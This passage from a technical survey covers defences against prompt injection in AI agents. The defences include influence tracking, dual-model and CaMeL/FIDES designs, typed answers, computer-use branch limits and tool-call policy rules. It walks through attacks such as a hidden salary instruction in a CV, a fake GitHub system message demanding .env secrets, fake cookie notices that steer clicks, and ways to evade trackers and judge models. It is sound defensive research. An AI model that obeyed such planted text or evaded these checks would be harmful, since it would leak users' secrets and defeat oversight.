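Here τ is the variance of the random shifts, and each *m* is the strength of the output's response in one independent direction. The working system estimates only the sum of the *m* values, which is quicker and gives an upper limit on the score.

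In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, the employer's hiring criteria contribute 27, and the remaining text contributes 16.

Štorek and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of six open models. They ranked the input tokens by their influence on each action and counted how many of the top 50 came from an injection or from private data. They measured how well this count separated runs with a violation from runs without one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.91 on AgentDojo, 0.92 on MSB, a benchmark of attacks through MCP tools, and 0.75 on AgentDAM, which tests whether browsing agents leak private data. RTBAS, an earlier method based on the model's attention, scored 0.84, 0.76 and 0.57 respectively.

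These scores cover all possible thresholds, so a developer can't use them to predict the false-alarm rate in practice. The test also relied on the benchmarks' record of exactly which tokens were malicious or private. A real framework may have only a label marking a whole email as untrusted, and harmless facts in it can legitimately influence the output.

Štorek and colleagues therefore give the one to three most influential passages to a second model, which makes the final decision to allow or deny the action. Given these passages, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5's judgements of complete AgentDojo and MSB runs at less than one eightieth of the cost. The influence ranking itself cost about $16 on the test sample, compared with $148 when GPT-5.5 did the ranking.

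The system calculates scores as the model writes a sensitive argument, so it could block the call before it runs. The study reports how much money and how many tokens the method uses, but not how long it would delay a live agent. It also shows that the method can work without access to the agent's own model, since scores from a model with 0.6 billion parameters were almost as useful for judging runs of a model 200 times larger.

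Štorek and colleagues also prove a form of soundness, which the proof checker Lean has verified. As the random shifts become very small, the true information flow exceeds the score by at most an error that shrinks faster than τ. This guarantee applies only to very small shifts, but an attacker can replace whole sentences.

The measure can miss a passage's influence when the model is confident. Suppose the model has only two possible next tokens and gives one of them probability *p*. The responses *m* are then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when *p* is 0.99. A passage that makes the model almost certain of its answer can therefore receive a very low score. *Sightline* proves that low sensitivity cannot establish that an input had no effect, and Lean has verified this proof too. The two proofs are compatible, since a tiny shift in the passage changes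 little when the model is certain. Such cases are common, as Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the probability to other tokens in one in five outputs.

### Which inputs matter in ordinary program code

Many programs that are not agents insert values, such as a user's question, into placeholders in a fixed prompt for a language model, and may then run the output as code. In *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to those values. They collected 9,083 placeholder-output pairs from 4,154 Python files, using GPT-5.2 to infer a plausible value for each placeholder and generate the output.

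They assigned each pair a category instead of a numerical score. The 24 categories range from verbatim copying through summaries and yes-or-no decisions to values the model ignored. In 15.4% of pairs, the value had no visible effect because the model ignored it, refused the request, or lacked the context or ability to use it. Marking every output as tainted was therefore right for about 85% of pairs. More precise tracking could improve on that only slightly in programs like these, though an agent with a long history probably carries more irrelevant text.

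Xu and colleagues then tested whether the labels help find security flaws. They took 353 pairs, each made up of a placeholder and a dangerous operation, such as running a database command. Human reviewers judged that in 110 pairs, an attacker who controlled the placeholder could affect the operation.

| Method | Missed flows (of 110) | False alarms (of 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every output | 0 | 243 |
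| Use the labels only | 2 | 204 |
| Ask Claude Opus 4.6, without labels | 22 | 28 |
| Ask Claude Opus 4.6, with labels | 32 | 9 |
| Filter by label, then ask Claude Opus 4.6 about the code | 14 | 2 |

The last method has a precision of 98.0% and finds 87.3% of the flows. But the labels alone removed only 39 of the 243 false alarms. Most of the improvement came from ordinary code analysis, which checks whether the program passes the model's output to the dangerous operation at all.

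This tool is for reviewing programs before release or auditing recorded calls, and it doesn't block actions. *Sightline*, a paper with the same first author, reports that labelling a placeholder this way takes about 10,000 tokens and 13 seconds, and offers a faster alternative. Its tool reads the model's attention, a record of how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. It was trained on labelled examples to recognise patterns that indicate the model used an input. On code from 2,103 groups of related repositories, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels while missing about 1% of real flows. It took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, which is fast enough to run before a tool call.

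### What survives when the label is an estimate

Regeneration keeps a firm guarantee because the estimate only decides which documents to leave out. If the framework keeps the original output and removes its label, security depends on the estimate being right. NeuroTaint and the placeholder labels have measured accuracy but no bound on how often they will miss a flow.

*Sightline* does bound the average chance of missing a real flow. It uses labelled calls to set a threshold that keeps this chance below a chosen level, such as 1%. The bound assumes that future calls come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. An attacker has an incentive to break that assumption by writing text unlike anything in the labelled set.

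Small error rates also add up over a long run. If untrusted text influences 20 calls and the tracker misses each flow independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one miss is about 18%. Everything derived from the output of a missed call can inherit the mistake, as it can when a source is labelled too leniently.

### Text that has influence but scores low

None of the four methods was tested against an attacker who knew about the tracker and rewrote text to evade it. Siddiqui and colleagues used harmless documents, Cai and colleagues used prepared scenarios, and Štorek and colleagues used the benchmarks' own attacks. Xu and colleagues added six real prompt-injection flaws from the agent framework OpenClaw. Their labels correctly separated the vulnerable versions from the repaired ones, but nobody had designed those attacks to produce a misleading label.

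Attackers could plausibly evade each kind of estimate. An injection that makes the model's next word almost certain would score low on a measure of sensitivity, and attackers already want that effect. The placeholder labels describe how the model handled one ordinary value, so a value that had no effect on the output in testing may have one once an attacker chooses its contents.

Methods that remove one source at a time can fail when sources repeat each other. If two emails contain the same instruction, removing either one leaves the other to cause the same action, so neither appears to matter. In *Sightline*'s tests on duplicated content, removing single inputs scored only 0.54 to 0.69 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, while *Sightline* itself scored at least 0.99. NeuroTaint's last check also replaces sources one at a time, so it may have this weakness, although its text comparisons could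 still catch a copied address. The regeneration method avoids the problem by removing all the untrusted documents together.

NeuroTaint's judging model is also exposed to prompt injection, because it reads the original history with the attacker's text still in it. An attacker could include text telling the judge that the agent would have made the call anyway.

*AttriGuard* (2026) directly tests evasion of a related defence, which checks whether a tool call would still occur if the external data could no longer give commands. The test adapted the search that Nasr and colleagues used against filters, and allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate was low, and a further test on Gemini 2.5 raised the limit to 500 attempts. Some attacks got through by presenting the action as a natural part of the user's task instead of commanding it. The estimate of influence was not at fault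 in these cases, because the user's request could plausibly have covered the attacker's action.

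## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

If the model that chooses a tool call never reads untrusted text, the framework doesn't need to estimate how that text influenced the call. But something else still has to read the emails and web pages, and the agent has to use their contents.

### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent into two language models. The planning model has the tools and receives the user's request, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model processes untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes that an attacker could take it over at any moment. An ordinary program called the controller passes messages between the two models and keeps untrusted text in variables.

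Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The planning model requests the latest email and asks the controller to store it in a variable, $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The planning model asks for a summary of $VAR1 from the quarantined model.
4. The controller inserts the email into that prompt, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer in $VAR2.
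5. The planning model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no function for deleting anything. Its summary might repeat the instruction, so the controller must never show that summary to the planning model. Willison allows one exception, which is when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then pass the answer to the planning model after checking that it is one of those categories.

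Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single later feature that lets untrusted text reach the planning model would undo the protection. An attacker could also still target the user by hijacking a summary to include instructions to paste encoded private data into the attacker's website.

### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

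The dual-model pattern protects the choice of tools, but not the values passed to them. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accepted the criticism. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planning model correctly chooses to find the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model reads the notes, and an attacker who can write in them can make it return a different address. The agent then makes only the calls the user wanted, but sends the document to the attacker.

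Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking data as well. The planning model writes a complete program in a restricted version of Python, based on the user's request and the tool descriptions. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email?", notes, type=Email)
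document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. It also attaches tags, called capabilities, that record each value's source and who may read it. Here the address comes from the untrusted notes. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the framework asks the user before sending anything to an unknown address. Requiring the answer to be an email address doesn't help, because the attacker's address is also valid.

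*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's basic guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs, but cannot add a branch. This guarantee doesn't depend on policies, which CaMeL needs only to protect the values passed to tools.

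The design requires somebody to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions. The planning model also has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any of that output, so each tool needs an exact description of its output format. But the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own device, and the company that hosts the planning model never sees the user's emails.

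Python is convenient because language models write it well, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as exceptions and dynamic typing make it hard to guarantee where information flows, and recommends a purpose-built language instead. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands later found ways to leak data past CaMeL's tracking.

Two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original AgentDojo evaluation, and Garby and colleagues explain both. In one, the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers consider this outside their threat model, but it closely resembles ordinary invoice fraud, so an office would still need a defence against it. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic check counted the harmless quotation as a successful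 attack.

### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

CaMeL hides all tool results from the planning model. FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, hides a result only if reading it would make the context's label more restrictive. FIDES extends their taint-tracking loop, so the planning model chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance.

When a tool returns a result, the framework compares the result's label with the context's label. If the context is already at least as restricted, the framework adds the result to the history. Otherwise, it stores the result and its label in a variable and adds only the variable's name to the history. It can do this for individual fields, so if an email has an authenticated sender and an untrusted body, the planning model sees the sender's address and a placeholder for the body. The history stays trusted, so reading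 one newsletter no longer restricts every later call.

The planning model can pass a variable as an argument without seeing its contents. The framework inserts the stored value just before the call, and the value keeps its own label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message in the same call.

Two more tools let the planning model work with hidden text. An inspect tool reveals a variable and adds its label to the context. A query tool sends a question and a variable to the quarantined model, then stores the answer in a new variable. The planning model can specify the type of answer, such as true or false. Constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format, enforces that type.

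### A meeting request, call by call

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the top three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A basic agent needs two calls, but it chooses the second after reading text from strangers. FIDES uses five:

1. `read_emails(number=3)` returns untrusted text. The framework stores it in `#read_emails_0`, and the planning model sees only that name.
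2. `query_llm("check for meeting", #read_emails_0, output="bool")` has the quarantined model read the emails and answer true or false. The framework stores the answer in `#query_llm_0`.
3. `inspect(#query_llm_0)` shows the planning model the word "true". If it had been "false", the agent would have stopped here.
4. `query_llm("extract event details", #read_emails_0, output="dict(event_details)")` has the quarantined model extract the details that the calendar needs. They go into `#query_llm_1`, which the planning model never reads.
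5. `set_event(#query_llm_1)` creates the event.

After step 3, the context contains an untrusted value, so a strict policy would block step 5. To avoid this, FIDES adds the data type to the label. The types form a lattice, with Booleans below choices from a fixed list and those choices below free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted Boolean but block an untrusted string, which is a limited form of endorsement.

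The attacker can still invent a meeting and choose its time and participants. This may be acceptable, because anyone who can email the user could openly ask for the same meeting. But if the calendar sends invitations, the policy should also check the participants.

### How many bits an answer can carry

However an attacker writes the three emails, the planning model receives only "true" or "false", so the attacker controls at most one bit of information. With *n* permitted answers, the limit is log₂ *n* bits. For example, a choice between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding an email gives the attacker at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

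Bits from separate answers add up, so ten yes-or-no answers can carry 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations). Free text of 200 characters, drawn from 64 symbols, can carry 1,200 bits, which is more than enough for a detailed command.

The bound holds only if nothing else from the quarantined model reaches the planning model, including explanations and error messages. A list of Booleans with no length limit could encode a whole sentence. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues therefore cap the length of lists and allow only integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed set (*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, 2025). The permitted answers should also include a failure value for when the text doesn't contain the information. Girrens and Wang tell their quarantined model to use such a value when one is available.

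Limiting the number of bits in an answer restricts the attacker's choices but doesn't limit the damage. If an agent pays any invoice that is judged genuine, one false yes is enough to steal the money. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to book a hotel if its rating is above 4, so a false "true" would make the agent book a hotel rated 4 or lower. A planning model that keeps asking questions about a secret can also leak it one answer at a time, as with the ten-character password. For each question, a developer should therefore consider the worst outcome that each permitted answer could cause.

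Jacob and colleagues apply typed answers to a coding agent that fixes bugs reported on GitHub, where anyone can file a report. The quarantined model returns details such as the file, the line number and the type of bug. Because free text isn't allowed, the file name must come from a fixed list. In a repository with 4,096 files, an attacker can pass at most 12 bits of information through the choice of file, plus whatever the line number and bug type can carry. The attacker can send the agent to the wrong file, but cannot tell it to create a new file containing a backdoor. However, the agent loses the reporter's explanation of the bug, which is often the most useful part of the report.

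A second agent, which shops online, uses a quarantined model to turn each customer review into two numbers, one of which rates from 0 to 10 how strongly the review supports the product. Jacob and colleagues report that no injections succeeded against any of their protected agents. But they exclude misleading information from their threat model, so they don't count a fake review that earns a 10 as an attack.

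### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data says. If *S*(*d*) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data is *d*, the condition is

```
the sets S(d), taken over every possible d, have a sequence in common.
```

A task is data dependent if the calls it requires depend on what the untrusted data says. Forwarding three emails to a colleague is not data dependent, because it takes the same calls whatever the emails say. The same is true of sending a summary, if a quarantined model writes it. The meeting request is data dependent because the data determines whether the agent should create an event.

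By this classification, 26 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need only variables, and another 51 need a quarantined model to extract or summarise text. The other 20 are data dependent.

When a task has only a few possible next steps, as the meeting request does, a typed answer can select one. This doesn't work when the data states the task. In the earlier to-do app example, an entry could require any tool with any arguments. If the planning model reads the entries, the policy will block most useful actions. Instead of reading them, the model could write a program that has a branch for every tool and uses the entries to select one, but an attacker could then select a branch through an entry too. Garby and colleagues saw CaMeL write such a program when a user asked it to follow the instructions in a file. With policy checks switched off, an attack succeeded, although the agent had technically followed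 its plan.

A plan made in advance can fail even without an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on legitimate tasks happened because the agent needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. In some cases, another agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The program used the wrong data because the planning model hadn't included a check for this.

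### How FIDES performed on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested three agents. The basic agent reads all tool results directly. The variable-passing agent stores untrusted results in variables but cannot inspect or query them. FIDES can do both. These are the numbers of successful injections against each agent with GPT-4o, after manual correction of AgentDojo's counts:

| Agent | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
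|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variable passing | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text greatly reduced the number of successful attacks, but FIDES needed policy checks to stop the rest. Without them, it could still reveal an untrusted variable and follow instructions inside it.

The zeros need some qualification. The labels covered every field that the benchmark attacks, so the test did not measure the effect of mislabelling. Costa and colleagues also did not count an attack as successful if their policies permitted the resulting action, such as creating a calendar event with no participants.

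A more serious gap is that the bank transfer policy in the FIDES tests checked whether untrusted text had influenced the choice of call, but ignored the labels on the call's arguments. An agent could therefore send money to an account number that an attacker had planted in an invoice, as long as the planning model had not read the invoice. The email policy had the same gap, so it would not have stopped the attack on Bob's document. FIDES can require a trusted recipient, but the tests didn't use that option. They were also a poor test of planted values, because the attack text spelled out tool calls.

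The following table shows utility without an attack, with policy checks on. OpenAI's o1 is a model that reasons at length before it answers.

| Environment | Basic, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 37.0% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 73.0% | 41.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 47.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

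Across the four environments, FIDES scored on average about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 points higher when both used o1. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's average from 50% to 61% and its travel score by 27 points. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made an unnecessary call that restricted the context. Hiding text helped little in travel, where the policy was already lenient.

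These comparisons apply the same checks to both agents. A company that runs an unprotected agent would see a larger drop, because the basic agent with o1 averaged 84% without checks. Protection therefore lowered the average by about 23 points, even with the better model.

A perfect planning model should complete all the data-independent tasks under these policies. These make up only 56% of tasks in banking and 57% in Slack, and FIDES with o1 already came close to those rates, so a better model alone probably wouldn't help much there. A few successes were lucky. In one, the user asked for a new password if any transaction looked suspicious, and GPT-4o judged a payment by its size without reading the untrusted description.

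Typed answers might help with the remaining tasks, but the evaluation did not include constrained decoding, so it does not show how well the meeting-request method works in practice. Microsoft has since added variables and a quarantined model to its agent framework.

### CaMeL with newer models

Newer models are better at planning in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinating agent assigns to four specialist agents. When every agent used CaMeL, task completion fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

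They also divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% on average, and from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these fixed attacks can't be used to measure what CaMeL adds to such a model. Adaptive attacks would be a better test.

All the remaining successful attacks crossed from one agent to another. One agent had treated a web page as data, but put the page's text into a message that the next agent read as a user's instructions. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass such text in separate variables, no attacks succeeded. The change lowered utility on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

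### Agents that operate a screen

Planning in advance is hardest for computer-use agents, which look at a screen and control a mouse and keyboard. A function for sending email always does the same thing, but a click can open a menu or confirm a payment, depending on what is under the pointer. The planning model can't look at the screen to find out, because a web page may contain an attacker's text.

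Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, have the planning model prepare for many possible screens. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, writes one long program that repeats three steps. A quarantined vision model describes the screen, a second quarantined query checks whether the description matches an expected state, and the program clicks or types according to the answer. The plans are much longer than CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo:

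| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

Roughly half of each plan is made up of alternatives that a given run never uses. Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. On 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 28.4% at the first attempt and 56.9% within five attempts. Achieving the higher rate depends on being able to recognise which attempt worked. Repeated attempts are also less acceptable outside a benchmark, where each one might send a message or buy something.

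They also adapted FIDES to computer use. It completed a similar share of tasks but used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with about 1.9 times for CaMeL-NOVA, because FIDES calls the planning model again at every step with the full history.

An attacker can affect which planned actions a CaMeL-NOVA agent takes, but cannot add an action to the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The vision model found the fake notice, the program clicked on it as planned, and the agent arrived at the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped the attack in simple image advertisements but not in interactive ones. A second vision model could not reliably tell fake notices from real ones. Small changes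 to an advertisement's pixels also got past both checks.

If a run reached 40 yes-or-no checks, an attacker who controlled every answer would have up to 40 bits of influence. Plans for computer use need many branches to work, so the bound is less reassuring here than in the meeting-request example, where it was small. The actions each branch allows matter more than the number of bits.

### Limits on each branch

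*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 101 tasks for this problem. Attacks succeeded in 67 of 74 test configurations against an ordinary agent and in 65 of 74 against CaMeL-NOVA, so fixing the plan in advance gave almost no protection against this kind of attack.

Their defence, COBRA, has the planning model attach limits to each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content. The limits state which websites and tools the branch may use and which values it may send. Ordinary code then checks the web requests and tool calls that result from the agent's clicks. None of the benchmark's 199 attack cases succeeded against COBRA, and COBRA kept 97% of CaMeL-NOVA's utility on the harmless versions. However, the planning model can make mistakes when it writes the limits. In a separate check of 30 cases,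 one set of limits was too strict and another allowed an action that the user had not authorised.

COBRA is much less useful when the user wants the agent to act on what it finds. In 11 tasks, the user's request left out a necessary value, such as a delivery address, and COBRA asked for it. It completed 10 of these tasks when a simulated user supplied the value, but none when the user told it to use the value on file.

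On a broader set of 361 desktop tasks, an unprotected agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% within five attempts, and COBRA with the same model in both roles completed 38.8%. With Kimi K2.5, completion fell from 42.1% to 25.5%. So planning without seeing the screen still substantially reduces task completion, even with models from 2026.

COBRA's checks cannot detect some attacks. If a checkout request contains only item numbers, the checks cannot confirm the price shown on the screen. A compromised tool server can receive exactly the call the user wanted and secretly do something else, as happened in 13 cases in another benchmark. If two comments posted to the same page differ only in their wording, the checks cannot judge whether one is harmful.

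A manipulated summary also gets through all these designs, because the agent delivers it as planned. Costa and colleagues note that the summary still has its untrusted label, so an application could mark the text as untrusted or refuse to show it. Marking the text seems more practical, but the reader then has to decide whether to believe it.

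## Checking each tool call against a policy

Labels and hidden variables prevent harm only if the framework blocks unsafe tool calls. To decide whether to block a call, the policy check in the taint-tracking loop compares the call's labels with a rule that somebody wrote for that tool.

### Two rules for a tool call

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. A later study by largely the same Microsoft team, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), calls them trusted action and permitted flow.

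The trusted-action rule is for consequential tools, such as those that pay money or delete files. Suppose the choice of tool has the label ℓ₀ and the arguments have the labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The framework runs the tool only if

```
ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (trusted, any confidentiality)
```

Under this rule, a single untrusted argument blocks the call. Kolluri and colleagues let the policy's author choose which arguments must be trusted, so the body of an email can be exempt.

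The permitted-flow rule is for tools that send data. If *R* is the set of recipients and *S* is the set of people who may read the data, the framework runs the tool only if

```
R ⊆ S
```

In other words, every recipient must already have permission to read what the agent is sending.

Enforcing only permitted flow doesn't stop prompt injection, because an attacker can still make the agent delete a file or send a false message to people who are allowed to read it. But this policy limits the damage, because private data doesn't reach anyone who isn't already allowed to read it. Enforcing only trusted action prevents an attacker's text from causing a tool call, but the agent can still send a secret to the wrong person by mistake.

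For a tool that sends data, a policy can require one of the rules, both, or either:

| Context and arguments | Recipients may read the data | Trusted action only | Permitted flow only | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Trusted | No | Allow | Block | Block | Allow |
| Untrusted | Yes | Block | Allow | Block | Allow |
| Untrusted | No | Block | Block | Block | Block |

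Kolluri and colleagues use the "either" policy for tools that send data. It enforces robust declassification, which means an agent may release private data to new readers only if untrusted data could not have influenced the decision. For example, if a user asks the agent in a new session to send a private contract to an outside lawyer, the framework allows the call, but it blocks the same call if the agent has already read a stranger's email in that session.

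Costa and colleagues reason that a release in a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. That assumption is reasonable for defending against attackers, but it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. If the framework treats email from colleagues as trusted, the "either" policy would let Alex's agent send Priya's sales figures to Marco without asking, whereas permitted flow would catch the mistake. An office worried about such mistakes should therefore require permitted flow for every message, even though users will have to approve more of them.

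### A malicious issue on GitHub

Microsoft's post *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) applies these rules to an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent can read issues, post comments, and read and write files. An attacker files a public issue about a failed build and adds a fake system message at the end. The message claims that a maintainer has authorised access to the repository's secrets, and tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post the contents as a reply.

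The developer has labelled public issues (untrusted, public) and repository files (trusted, private). The comment tool accepts only a public context, and the file-writing tool refuses an untrusted one. The developer has also switched off the hiding of untrusted text in variables, so the model reads the fake message and may believe it. If it does, the run goes like this:

| Step | Label of the new data | Context afterwards |
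|---|---|---|
| The user asks the agent to handle the issue | (trusted, public) | (trusted, public) |
| `read_issue` runs | (untrusted, public) | (untrusted, public) |
| `read_file(".env")` runs | (trusted, private) | (untrusted, private) |
| The agent requests `post_comment` | None, because the framework blocks the call | (untrusted, private) |

The file read succeeds because the developer put no restriction on that tool. The secret is then in the context but has not left the system. When the agent tries to publish it, the framework blocks the call because the context is private and the destination is public. This is the permitted-flow rule with everyone as a recipient, and it works even if nothing recognises the attack.

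Now suppose the fake message tells the agent to overwrite a build configuration file instead. The context again starts as (trusted, public) and becomes (untrusted, public) once the agent has read the issue. When the agent requests `write_file`, the trusted-action rule blocks the call because the attacker's issue is in the context, which stays (untrusted, public). The permitted-flow rule would not have blocked the call, since no private data was involved.

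The same rule blocks useful work. Microsoft gives the agent the file-writing tool to correct obvious typos, but the agent needs approval to correct a typo that a stranger reports.

The code restricts comments only on confidentiality, although according to the post the framework refuses all comments while any untrusted content is in scope. An attacker could therefore make the agent post a false or abusive comment, as long as it contained nothing private. The stricter rule described in the post would prevent this, but a person would then have to approve every reply, because every public issue is untrusted.

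The example also depends on the label for `.env`. Microsoft warns that the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the developer had forgotten to label the file-reading tool, the context would have stayed (untrusted, public) and the agent would have published the passwords.

### Permission rules that ignore provenance

An ordinary permission system checks who is making a request and what is being requested, but not what influenced the request. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells such a system for agents, called AgentCore Policy, which works at a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools. It became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* that the check must run outside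 the agent because the model's plan cannot be trusted.

For each call, the policy engine checks the user's identity, the tool and the arguments against rules written in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. The engine denies a call unless at least one rule permits it, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. A $300 refund on a recent order goes through. A $600 refund fails because no rule permits it, and a $300 refund on a four-month-old order fails because the "forbid" rule overrides the "permit" rule.

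The information these rules use varies in reliability. A customer's tier can come from a login token, which the model cannot alter, but the refund amount comes from the model's tool call. The engine can limit the amount without identifying whether the user, the model or an attacker chose it.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a customer's complaint, and the complaint contains a hidden instruction to refund $499 on a recent order. The employee is allowed to issue refunds and the amount is under the limit, so AgentCore allows the refund call. But the trusted-action rule blocks it, because the agent has read untrusted text.

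Conversely, if the employee directly requests an $800 refund and the agent has read nothing else, the trusted-action rule allows the call but AgentCore denies it. AgentCore would also deny an $800 refund that the model requested by mistake. Labels can't catch that mistake when the context is trusted, so a company that lets agents issue refunds needs both kinds of rule.

AgentCore can also consider earlier calls in the same session, using an extension of Cedar called Dogwood. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes, for example, stopping an agent from contacting outsiders after it has handled confidential data. This has much the same effect as labelling the whole session secret.

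A rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* comes closer to tracking where a value came from. It permits a transfer only to an account that the agent's balance-lookup tool returned within the past hour. The agent cannot pay an account whose number the model hallucinated or found only in a stranger's invoice. But the rule matches values in a log of calls and does not record what prompted those calls. An attacker with an account at the same bank could make the agent look up that account and then pay it.

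Rules about past calls are also easy to get wrong. InfoQ describes a $5,000 limit and three transfers of $2,000 requested at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on these rules. These rules cover only one session, and the caller supplies the session ID, so a caller can reset a limit by starting a new session.

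A single rule language can handle both permissions and provenance. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) describes rules that query a record of how data was derived, across any number of steps, and can also require a chain of approvals.

### Who writes the rules

The two label rules apply to almost any tool, so most of the work is deciding which tools are consequential and which arguments must be trusted. Even experts can leave gaps, as the bank transfer policy in the FIDES tests showed. Microsoft lets tool server authors publish a policy for each tool, and lets gateway operators write policies for servers that have none.

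AgentCore's rules contain a company's own limits, such as the maximum refund, so AWS expects security and compliance staff to write them. Many of them don't know Cedar, so AWS lets them write rules in English, which a language model translates into Cedar.

Software then checks that each translated rule refers to real tools and arguments, and looks for logical errors, such as a rule that can never permit anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also show how an edit changes what a rule permits. In an example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An edit then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The rule now permits a discount on 73 limited-edition items that it previously blocked, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter.

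A rule can pass all of these checks and still not mean what its author intended, as AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* acknowledges. For example, "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three per customer or three per account, and "after a transfer" could include a transfer that failed.

In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured how often translating requirements into Cedar policies goes wrong. They compared generated policies with correct ones in 200 cases, and counted a match only if both permitted exactly the same requests. When a model generated the policy directly, it matched in 66.0% of cases. Policies from their own system, AutoCedar, matched in 89.0%. AutoCedar divides the requirements into small statements, has a person or a model approve each one, and then uses Cedar's verifier to check the final policy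 against the approved statements.

One of their examples shows how a valid rule can still be wrong. A musician wants her band members to be able to download her new album. A rule that checks whether a user has the role "band member" would also let members of every other band download it. No later check can detect the mistake, because the rule is consistent with its own definitions, so the reviewer has to notice it when approving those definitions.

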